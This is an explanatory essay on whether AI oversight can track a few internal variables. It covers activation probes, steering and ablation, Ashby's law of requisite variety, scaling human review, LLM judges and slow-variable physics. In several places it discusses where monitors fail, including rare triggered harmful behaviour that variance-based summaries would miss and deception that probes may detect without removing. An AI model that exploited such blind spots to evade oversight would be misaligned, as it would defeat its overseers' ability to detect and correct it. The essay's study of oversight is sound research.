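# Can oversight of AI models target a few variables instead of matching their complexity?

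## What would it mean to oversee a model through a few variables?

Overseeing an AI model means observing it, judging whether its behaviour is acceptable, and acting on that judgement. This is hard for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can follow what each one contributes. Some people conclude from Ashby's law, a 1950s result in cybernetics, that an overseer has to be as complex as the model. Others hope that an overseer can ignore nearly all of the model's detail and work with a few variables.

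An engineer can oversee a tank of compressed air through a few variables. A litre of ordinary air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of every one. The engineer instead reads a pressure gauge and a thermometer, and opens a valve if the pressure gets too high. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare large neural networks to gases in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, noting that the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is derived for infinitely many particles but still describes real parcels of gas. They think a theory that tracks each parameter of a large network is almost hopeless, and that regularities usually appear in aggregate statistics.

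They also warn that most such statistics obey no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The analogy to a gas is also loose. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, and collisions soon wipe out any special arrangement of them, whereas the arrangement of a network's parameters is the whole product of its training. So we can't assume that a network has a variable like pressure until someone has found one and tested it.

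The pressure of a gas is a *collective variable*, a single number that summarises the state of many parts. A *slow variable* is a collective variable that changes much more slowly than the rest of the system, which adjusts to it. When a piston slowly compresses a gas, for example, the volume is a slow variable because the molecules settle into each new volume almost at once. An *order parameter* is a collective variable whose value shows which phase or regime a system is in. Density, for example, distinguishes liquid water from steam.

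*Sufficiency* is the property that everything else depends on. Variables *z* are sufficient for an outcome *y* if, for someone who knows *z*, the rest of the system's state adds nothing about *y*:

$$P(y \mid z, \text{rest}) = P(y \mid z).$$

Whether a few variables are enough always depends on the outcome being predicted. If a gas tank is sound, its pressure may be enough to predict whether it will burst, but pressure is irrelevant to whether the gas is poisonous.

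### From a prompt to a single number

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. Finally, the model turns the result into a score for every possible next token. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes along the way. They change with every prompt, while parameters stay the same unless someone trains the model further, so activations are the natural place to look for what a model is doing right now.

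Most work on directions concerns one set of activations, the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which is far fewer than the number of parameters but many more than a few.

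The individual coordinates don't have any special status either, because one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect the 117th number in the list to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for *directions*, which are fixed vectors that may involve all the coordinates.

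Suppose a researcher runs a toy model with three-dimensional activations on many French prompts and many English ones, and the average activations are (5, 5, 2) for French and (2, 1, 2) for English. Subtracting the English average from the French one gives (3, 4, 0), a vector of length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is the difference-in-means method, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used way to find such directions.

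A new prompt produces the activation **h** = (6, 3, 1). Projecting it onto **d** means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results: 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. The French average projects to 7 and the English average to 2, so this prompt looks French. But the activations (10, 0, 0) and (6, 3, −50) also project to 6. The projection discards everything that does not lie along **d**, which leaves only one number to check but could hide differences that matter.

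A *probe* is a classifier built on the reading. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes a common version, in which training finds a weight for each coordinate. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then turns the weighted sum into a probability, with one half as the cut-off. If the toy probe uses **d** as its weights and subtracts 4.5, the midpoint between the two averages, it gives the new prompt a probability of σ(1.5), or about 82%, of being French.

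*Steering* changes the activation, usually by replacing **h** with **h** + α**d**, where α sets the strength. With α = −4, the toy activation becomes (3.6, −0.2, 1), which projects to 2, the English average. A gentler variant only limits the projection. A cap of 4 would change **h** to (4.8, 1.4, 1) and would not affect activations from English prompts.

*Ablation* removes the component along the direction, replacing **h** with **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**. Here that gives (2.4, −1.8, 1), which projects to zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a version that removes the component at every token and in every layer; otherwise a later layer could add it back. Zero may not be a neutral value, though. In the toy model it is below the English average, so ablation gives the activation a projection that neither group of prompts normally produces.

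All three tools assume that the property of interest lies roughly along a straight line in activation space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. Oversight through a few variables needs only the weak form, provided that the features that matter for safety are approximately directions.

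To change one concept without affecting others, steering also needs their directions to be perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as the ideal case for concepts that do not logically interfere. Suppose the toy model encodes formality along (0, 1, 0). That direction is not perpendicular to **d**, so the steering step that made the prompt look English also lowered its formality reading from 3 to −0.2. In practice, directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, and they can shift from layer to layer.

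*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows why steering need not work just because the residual stream is a sum, though people sometimes argue that it should. If someone adds a vector at layer 10, the later layers receive a different input, and because they contain non-linear steps, their own contributions change too. The final stream is not the old one plus the added vector, or plus any simple function of it. Adding vectors often has the intended effect, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find functions that behave this way, but this is an empirical finding about particular models and directions.

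### Sensing, judging and acting

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), any working control loop consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, and switches the heating on or off. The EU's AI Act divides oversight in much the same way. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and intervene or stop the system.

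These jobs may need different numbers of variables. Stopping a model takes one bit, because someone either presses a button or doesn't, but knowing when to press it could take far more.

Chin and colleagues point out that sensing is always partial and that the goal should determine what to measure. This is mildly encouraging for oversight through a few variables, since no overseer can measure everything. It also means that choosing the right variables depends on first listing the right outcomes.

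An overseer usually needs more context than a single variable provides to judge what a model is doing. The value along a "weapons" direction could be high during a history lesson or a request for bomb-making instructions, so the overseer needs at least one more variable to tell them apart. Someone also has to choose the threshold above which a value is flagged. Lowering it misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms, and even a very accurate probe can't determine which error is worse.

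Being able to read a property from a direction does not guarantee that steering along that direction will change the model's output. Suppose a second toy network writes the same property into its first and third coordinates, but its later layers use only the third. A probe on the first coordinate would read the property perfectly, yet steering along that coordinate would have no effect, just as bending the needle of a pressure gauge does not change the pressure of the gas. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues more generally that a readable direction may be a by-product with no causal connection to the output. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) adds that the direction that best separates two kinds of activation need not be the best one to steer along.

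For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, treats an ordinary probe as evidence only of what someone can decode from the activations. A causal claim requires intervening on the direction the probe finds. The survey also distinguishes detecting a representation of deception from removing the deceptive behaviour.

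A direction can be causally useful for producing a behaviour without being strictly necessary for it, a distinction that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws. If adding the direction brings the behaviour on but removing it fails to abolish the behaviour, the model has some other way to produce it. A useful direction may be enough for an overseer who wants to encourage a behaviour, but ruling one out requires knowing about the other ways the model can produce it, which is much harder. The best-known candidate for a safety control, a direction tied to refusing harmful requests, has to be tested for both usefulness and necessity.

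### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

People who are optimistic about overseeing a model through a few variables often argue that neural networks are "really" low-dimensional. They can mean at least three things by this, and none of them implies the others.

One geometric claim is that the activations occupy few of the dimensions available to them. If activations in a 4,000-dimensional stream stayed close to a 50-dimensional subspace, an overseer could record and search 50 numbers per token and lose little information. The evidence from the architecture is mixed. Elhage and colleagues report that token embeddings mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, but layers can store information in the rest, and they expect heavy demand for that space. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It is more plausible that each feature, such as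 sentiment, takes up only a direction or two, while thousands of features together fill the space.

A dimension that barely varies can still be dangerous. Suppose one dimension is zero on all but one prompt in a million, and on that prompt it switches on harmful behaviour. A summary that keeps only the dimensions with the most variation would discard that dimension.

A separate claim is that *behaviour* has few degrees of freedom, whatever happens inside the model. A car has thousands of parts, but its driver controls it with a wheel and some pedals. If models' misbehaviour varied along a few axes, an overseer would know how many things to check and how many independent corrections to keep ready. This could be true even if the activations varied along thousands of dimensions, since a network may do a lot of varied work to produce a yes or a no. Conversely, a single activation could produce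 many behaviours if it had fifty thousand possible values and each selected a different word. A simple pattern in behaviour also doesn't guarantee a matching direction inside the model, so the overseer might have to use prompts or output filters instead.

The remaining claim is about training, which changes the parameters in many small steps. These steps trace a path through a space of billions of dimensions, and the hope is that a few variables can describe that path, or at least some of its important statistics. Simon and colleagues collect simplified networks for which mathematicians can reduce training to equations in a few variables. They also point out that, for realistic networks within one family of designs, the test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen) follows a power law in just three quantities: computing power, the amount of data and the size of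 the network.

This would give an overseer forecasts and early warnings. A developer could compare a training run with its expected course and stop or change it before the model is finished. But the loss is an average. If a model picks up a dangerous habit that shifts the loss by 5 units on one token in a million, the average moves by 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

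## Does Ashby's law require an overseer as complex as the model?

W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics, the science of control in machines and living things, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. His proof fits in a small table, and it establishes less than the usual quotation, "only variety can destroy variety", suggests. That wording seems to require that a controller be as complicated as the thing it controls.

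Ashby treated control as a game. A *disturbance* threatens to push an *essential variable*, such as an animal's temperature, out of its acceptable range. A *regulator* sees the disturbance and chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. *Variety* is the number of different disturbances, responses or outcomes, and people often count it in bits, so that eight possibilities make three bits. Suppose there are six disturbances and three responses, with these outcomes:

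| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *f* | *e* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | *f* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 4 | *d* | *c* | *b* |
| 5 | *e* | *d* | *c* |
| 6 | *f* | *e* | *d* |

If the goal is outcome *a*, the regulator can get it against disturbances 1, 2 and 3 by answering with A, B and C. Outcome *a* doesn't appear in the rows for disturbances 4, 5 and 6, so the best the regulator can do there is get *d* every time, again by answering with A, B and C. This reduces six disturbances to two outcomes, and no other strategy could reduce them to one.

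This is because no column contains the same letter twice. A given response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three, and six disturbances need at least two outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

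Here that gives 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. If *a* and *d* are both acceptable, the regulator has succeeded. With only response A, all six outcomes would remain possible.

The condition about columns carries the whole argument, and it often fails. A tortoise's shell is a single response that turns all sorts of bites and knocks into nearly the same harmless outcome. Ashby covered such cases too. If one response can have the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the bound becomes

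$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - \log_2 k - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

When *k* is large, the regulator needs little variety. Summaries of the law often omit *k*, but it matters a great deal for AI.

There is also a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, *H*, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. Write *D* for the disturbance, *R* for the response and *E* for the outcome, and suppose that outcomes are at least as uncertain as disturbances once the response is known. Then

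$$H(E) \ge H(D) - [H(R) - H(R \mid D)].$$

The bracket is the *mutual information* between response and disturbance, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A regulator that chooses its responses at random has plenty of variety but no mutual information, so it removes nothing. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. A regulator is such a channel, and it is limited by how much information it can obtain and pass on.

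### How much control a bit of information buys

For oversight it is more natural to treat the model's own state as the uncertain thing. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound of this kind for any system, simple or complicated. They compare controllers that act without looking at the system's state, which they call open-loop, with closed-loop controllers, which measure first. If *X* is the system's state and *C* is what the controller does, the entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove satisfies

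$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C),$$

where the first term on the right is the most that any open-loop controller could remove and the second is the mutual information between controller and system. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of order.

Their example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. If the controller flips the bit without looking, the result is still random. A controller that looks first can ensure the bit ends up as 0 by flipping it only when it is 1. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy.

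Information can also help much less than that. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000, and otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the digits can lower the output's entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. Seeing the first digit brings it to 4.85, seeing two brings it to about 4.6, and only a player who sees all five can bring it to zero. Seeing the first two digits therefore lowers the entropy by only about 0.3 bits, and seeing the other three removes the rest.

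The open-loop term is a maximum over all starting conditions. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player could always enter 11111 and remove a whole bit. The bound has to allow for that bit even when the computer uses all 32 strings. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd also use the bound to show that a controller that removes *n* bits more than this maximum must have gathered at least *n* bits of information.

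The bound depends on how much entropy the overseer wants to remove and how much of that an open-loop action, one chosen without observing the system, could remove. It does not depend on the system's size. An off switch is the extreme case, because it stops the model whatever it was about to do, and using it requires no knowledge of the model's state. A sandbox that blocks all network access works in a similar way. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares ear plugs, which dull every sound without measuring any, with noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and play its inverse. The headphones need information because they are selective and can let voices through. An overseer needs information for the same reason, to stop what is harmful and leave what is useful alone.

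A model with low entropy can still be unsafe, because one that does the same harmful thing every time has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control, so their bound can show that an overseer has too little information but not that it has enough.

### What a "good regulator" has to contain

Another of Ashby's results seems to bear more directly on complexity. Conant and Ashby (1970) write in the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that the best and simplest regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". If "isomorphic" meant a part-by-part copy, only another large language model could adequately oversee a large language model.

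Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker. A system has states *S*, a regulator has responses *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of *Z*. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof supposes that, in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response leading to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome *z*₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and always using one of them would work equally well.

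The "model" in the title is just this function from states to responses. It can map a thousand different states to the same response if they all call for it. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model of the system. Conant and Ashby point out that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though these are unnecessarily complex.

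Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original good regulator paper has the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a maths paper. He objects that a regulator could copy the state it receives to its output and still count as a model, and that the proof implicitly assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. He shows how to fix this, but the repaired theorem still shows only that a good regulator behaves *as if* it worked out the state and then chose a response, which it may not actually do internally.

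Wentworth then finds conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary of it, and later receives more data that determines which decision it faces. It must decide optimally while storing as little information as possible, and the possible decisions are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. The smallest adequate summary then carries exactly the same information as a full probability distribution over the system's states.

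An overseer who had to be ready for any question about a model would need to be as complex as the model. An overseer with one fixed question can be simpler, because many different beliefs about the model lead to the same answer. Oversight also only has to keep behaviour acceptable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) points out that the good regulator theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

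Conant and Ashby's paper has a more useful lesson for oversight, which is that how well a regulator can work depends on where it gets its information. An *error-controlled* regulator reacts only after a disturbance has had an effect, like a centre in a cow's brain that makes the muscles produce more heat once the blood has started to cool. It can never remove all the variation, because it needs an error to react to. A *cause-controlled* regulator senses the disturbance itself, as the cow does when its skin feels cold air, and could in principle be perfect. An overseer who sees only a model's finished outputs can react to a harmful output only after the model has produced it. If the overseer could detect the beginnings of that output in the activations, they could act earlier.

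### The case against human oversight

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses both of Ashby's results to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He argues that successful control requires a model of the system, and people can't model a superintelligence. He also argues that restricting the AI doesn't help. The real world presents nearly endless possibilities, so an AI can handle them safely only if it has great variety, which Yampolskiy takes to mean the ability to create new knowledge. Limiting what the AI can come up with would remove the variety it needs to be safe.

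Yampolskiy considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself, because he argues that anyone who could control it could also control any easier case. The fact that people oversee today's chatbots tolerably well therefore doesn't refute his argument.

A less extreme version of the argument applies even if the AI is neither hostile nor incomprehensible. A team of people might supervise an AI system that always tells the truth, notices every potential problem, and asks them what to do whenever it is unsure. Even in this situation, which is about as favourable as a supervisor could hope for, the questions come faster as the system grows, but the people don't answer any faster.

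In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who takes 30 seconds over each case and chooses among four responses gets through 120 cases an hour and passes on at most 240 bits. If the system raises 1,024 cases an hour, each equally likely to need any of the four responses, it needs 2,048 bits. That is more than eight times what the reviewer can provide, however good their judgment. Eight more reviewers would be enough, but the system might then double in size.

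Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this reasoning to companies that run many AI agents at once. They argue that agents' behavioural variety grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy while human variety stays fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Companies that automate the launch of new agents make the problem worse, because the number of agents rises with demand while the capacity to oversee them stays the same.

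Their remedy is to multiply what each human can handle, by a factor they call *G*:

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}.$$

Automated triage, summaries, and rules that send only exceptions to a person all raise *G*. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment rather than on average. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy.

This is sensible advice for a company that runs hundreds of agents. The mathematical proof of failure doesn't work, though. It rests on a different inequality, in which *A* is the agents' behaviour and *O* is the oversight system:

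$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between *A* and *O*, which never exceeds the entropy of either variable. The inequality therefore holds for every overseer, even one who approves or rejects requests by tossing a coin, and however many agents there are. That leaves the plausible claim that the agents' variety will outgrow the reviewers'. Whether it is true depends on what one counts as variety.

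### Counting responses instead of states

Ashby's law concerns disturbances that need different responses. Let Σ be the set of disturbances an overseer might face. A set of responses *B* *controls* Σ if, for every disturbance in Σ, at least one response in *B* leads to an acceptable outcome. The requisite variety of Σ is the size of the smallest set of responses that controls it.

The number of disturbances enters this definition only as an upper limit. Suppose a model's state consists of ten yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 states, or ten bits. The right response is to let the model continue in 256 of these states, make it refuse in another 256, ask a person in another 256, and shut it down in the rest. Four responses control all 1,024 states, so the overseer needs two bits of response rather than ten. Ashby's extended bound gives the same answer. Any given response has the same outcome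 for every state in a group of 256, so log₂ *k* is 8, and the lower bound on the variety of outcomes is 10 − 8 − 2 = 0 bits.

The number of bits an overseer needs also depends on what it is trying to protect. If shutting the model down were acceptable in every state, that one response would be enough, and the overseer would need zero bits. In practice, developers want the model to be useful as well as safe, and keeping it useful raises the number of bits required.

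Chin and colleagues also make requisite variety one of four conditions for control in their account of control loops. They define it in this narrower way, as a system having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals. They count how often the system can intervene as part of that capacity, and the overworked reviewer could not intervene often enough.

Counting the responses needed instead of the possible states also removes much of the combinatorial explosion from multiple agents. Twenty agents with ten bits of state each have 2²⁰⁰ joint states. But if each agent needs one of four responses regardless of what the others are doing, the overseer needs only 20 separate two-bit decisions, 40 bits in total. This requirement grows in proportion to the number of agents, but it could grow faster if agents cause new kinds of trouble together. Telukunta and colleagues suggest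 that interaction risks grow with the square of the number of agents in the worst case. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and nobody knows how many of those pairs would need their own response.

A human reviewer can also cover more cases when most are harmless. If 1,000 of the 1,024 cases in each hour need no action, and a filter reliably picks out the other 24, the reviewer can handle those in 12 minutes. The four responses still have to be available, but the overseer rarely uses three of them. This is how triage raises *G*. The hard part is now making the filter reliable, since it does most of the overseeing.

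Counting responses can also overstate how much an overseer can control. Under Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's multi-scale law of requisite variety, a system needs enough variety at every scale on which its environment challenges it. Suppose 100 reviewers each watch one agent and can pause it. Together they have 100 bits of response. But if all 100 agents start misusing a shared service at the same moment, they need to be paused together, and reviewers who decide separately may not manage that in time. If the reviewers always act together, they can pause all the agents at once but have only one bit of response, so they can't pause a single bad agent without stopping the other 99.

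Controls with few variables tend to be at the large end of this scale. For example, a single setting that makes a model more cautious about everything suits a model that has become generally reckless, but it works poorly on one that misbehaves only when asked about a particular company.

Dewhurst (1991) raises a more basic objection in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good controller designs.

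The law is a tautology, but it is still useful. If four disturbances need four different responses, an overseer with only three can't handle them all, however well it is engineered. But all the empirical content is in the table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and nobody has that table for a language model. Counting parameters or possible outputs is no substitute. Dewhurst's worry about overlooked designs is also fair, since someone who remembers only the slogan will look for a cleverer supervisor before considering a shell, a sandbox or an off switch.

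### The cost of sorting

An overseer with four responses still has to know which one to give. In the example with 1,024 states, the overseer was assumed to know the class of each state already. The best reply for pessimists about oversight is that sorting states into a few classes may take as much information as the full state contains.

The standard illustration is *parity*, which is whether a number is odd or even. Suppose again that the model has ten yes-or-no features, and that it is dangerous exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". Two responses are now enough, so the requisite variety is one bit. But changing any one feature turns a safe state into a dangerous one or the reverse. Someone who knows nine of the features has nine bits of information about the state but none about whether it is dangerous, because the tenth is equally likely to be "yes" or "no".

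The usual tools for finding directions do no better. If all 1,024 states are equally likely, each feature is "yes" in half of the dangerous states and half of the safe ones. The two groups therefore have the same average, so their difference is zero and gives no direction. A linear probe on the ten features also fails, because no weighted sum of them separates odd from even.

Parity is easy to compute. A device with one bit of memory can go through the features in turn and flip its bit at every "yes", as long as it reads all of them. So parity doesn't show that an overseer must be as complex as the model, but it does show that an overseer who leaves out even one of a large model's many variables may learn nothing.

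Some questions with one-bit answers are much harder than parity. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. He concedes that developers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs, because they can design a system to have the properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He estimates a chance of about 91% that the first general AI will come from people who did not design it for safety. He bases this estimate on a comparison of attendance at a big machine-learning conference and at a safety workshop, assuming that safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else.

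That number deserves very little weight. The concession matters more, because if developers can influence a model's internal structure, they may be able to make the model easier to check. Checking is easiest when the model has already computed the distinction the overseer needs. A model that refuses dangerous requests must distinguish them from harmless ones somewhere in its computation, and if the result sits in the activations in a simple form, an overseer can read it without repeating that computation. In the parity example, a network might compute whether the count is odd and write the answer into one coordinate. A probe with a single non-zero weight would then read it perfectly.

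Targeting a few variables therefore helps only if the overseer can read them from the model. Training leads a network to compute distinctions that improve its performance on the training task, which may not be the ones an overseer cares about. Refusal is a promising case, because developers train models to refuse. There is less reason to expect a clear signal for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models contain such readable directions. Control engineers have separate conditions for estimating a target without knowing the full state.

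### Ashby's theory applied to AI judges

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much an overseer has to see, though in text and not in activations. It studies language models that judge other models' outputs, and treats each judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense. The experiments used seven public benchmarks and changed only what the judge could see.

In one of their cases, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey on top of a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The error isn't visible in the reply alone, but when the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

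Kumar and colleagues found the same thing at scale when they compared three judges on one benchmark. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On this benchmark, an overseer's access to the source material mattered far more than its sophistication.

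The judges kept 98% of their *recall*, the share of real errors that a judge finds, when they saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee models through a small part of what goes on in them, but something has to choose the 11%. Here it was the text nearest to the claims under examination, and finding it means comparing those claims with the whole source. That takes little work for a news article, but doing the same for a model's activations raises the sorting problem again.

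The overseer also didn't always have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built another judge from a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. When an assistant's text was based on a source, this judge found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model that saw the same source, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which tend to paraphrase, it scored 0.522, barely better than guessing. A much simpler overseer can therefore match a complex one when it has something definite to compare, but it can fail on a closely related task.

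Acting on the reports of a badly informed judge can also be worse than having no judge. In one experiment, a system followed a set of instructions and then revised its answers. It first satisfied 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task. It reached 87% when it was only asked to revise, and 90% when it was given a correct list of its mistakes. The damage from the badly informed judge grew with each round of feedback.

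These results fit Ashby's general picture, but they are weak evidence for anything more precise. Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable clauses, each with a threshold the result had to meet. Of the 81 they could test, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction, compared with about 40 expected if both directions were equally likely. Most of their quantitative predictions from the theory failed, and they base their design advice on the measurements instead. The theory worked well for predicting which judges would miss errors, because no judge can spot a contradiction with a passage it hasn't seen, but it poorly predicted how much each extra piece of information would help.

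## When do a few slow variables govern a large system?

Ashby's law doesn't help an overseer decide which variables to read. The physicist Hermann Haken worked on that problem by studying systems in which a few variables, the order parameters, come to determine all the rest. He called this the *slaving principle*. One of his examples was the laser. At low power, its atoms emit a jumble of separate light waves, as in a lamp. Above a critical power, they suddenly produce one ordered wave, and the strength of that wave's field is the order parameter for the whole device (Haken, *Synergetics*, 1980).

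Applause works in a similar way. In *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (2017), Haken describes an audience that claps irregularly until a few people find a rhythm and everyone else joins in. Their clapping sustains the rhythm that each of them follows, which Haken calls circular causality. Once they clap together, knowing the rhythm is enough to predict when any one person will clap.

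### Eliminating a fast variable

The simplest mathematical example has one slow variable, *u*, and one fast variable, *s*:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = au - us, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -bs + u^2.$$

Without interaction, *u* would grow at rate *a* and *s* would decay at rate *b*. But *u* increases *s*, and *s* slows the growth of *u*. If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10, *s* adjusts in about 1/*b* = 0.1 units of time, while *u* takes about 1/*a* = 10 units to change much.

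Since *s* is so much faster, we can treat *u* as constant while *s* settles. It settles where −*bs* + *u*² = 0, so *s* ≈ *u*²/*b*. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx au - \frac{u^3}{b} = 0.1u - 0.1u^3,$$

which no longer contains *s*. If *u* starts above zero, it rises or falls until it reaches 1, where *s* = 0.1. This step, called adiabatic elimination, replaces each fast variable with the value it would settle at. In a large system it might remove thousands of variables at once. *Linking fast and slow* (2023) gives the example of a person moving two fingers rhythmically, which Haken and his colleagues described with a single slow variable, the phase difference between the fingers.

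The reduced equation approximates the full system very well here. Near the steady state, *u* returns to 1 at a rate of 0.2 in the reduced equation and 0.204 in the full system. Someone who watched *u* alone would miss very little, because even if a disturbance raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.5, *s* recovers so quickly that *u* only dips to about 0.96.

Now let *a* and *b* both equal 1, so that neither variable is faster. The reduced equation still gives the right steady state for *u*, which is 1, but it predicts the wrong path there. Starting from *u* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.01, it predicts a smooth climb to 1. In the full system, *s* lags behind *u*, so *u* overshoots to almost 1.3 and then oscillates around 1 before it settles. No equation of this kind in *u* alone can reproduce the overshoot, because it allows only one rate of change for each value of *u*, and here *u* rises through 1.2 and later falls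 back through it. These oscillations appear whenever *b* is less than 8*a*.

An overseer who could see only *u* could not predict what happens next from a reading of *u*. When *u* = 1, *u* is rising if *s* = 0.5 but falling if *s* = 1.5.

In *Identification of Order Parameters and Invariant Manifolds for Stochastic Systems from Data*, Honisch and Friedrich add noise to the same two equations and ask whether the slow variable can be found from the data alone. One method looks for the direction along which the system drifts most slowly on average, and the other for the direction whose values have the highest entropy. Both seemed promising, but they had tried them only in two dimensions, and a language model's residual stream can have thousands.

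A wide gap between time scales does not guarantee that the slow variables govern a system. Adiabatic elimination assumes that the fast variables settle down when the slow ones are held fixed. If they oscillate instead, one can often use their average. But *Slow Stochastic Switching by Collective Chaos of Fast Elements* (2013) studies a system in which many fast elements are collectively chaotic and make a single slow element switch between states at irregular times. The slow variable in this system is easy to identify but does not govern the system's behavior.

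In *Nonlinear Equations. The Slaving Principle*, Haken shows how to eliminate most variables near critical points, where a system's old state becomes unstable. *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) finds that reduction works best when some variables are almost neutral, meaning that the system barely pushes them back after a disturbance. Nobody has shown that a language model in ordinary use is near such a critical point. The slaving principle is therefore a reason to look for slow variables in networks, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will find any.

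### What becomes of the variables left out

When there is no wide gap, one can still write an exact equation for *u*. The second equation can be solved for *s* in terms of its starting value and the history of *u*. Putting the solution into the first equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\,u(t) \;-\; u(t)\int_0^t e^{-b(t-\tau)}\,u(\tau)^2\,d\tau \;-\; u(t)\,s(0)\,e^{-bt}.$$

The first term depends only on the present value of *u*. The integral depends on *u*'s past values, so it acts as a memory. The last term depends on the initial value of *s*, so it looks like noise to someone who sees only *u*.

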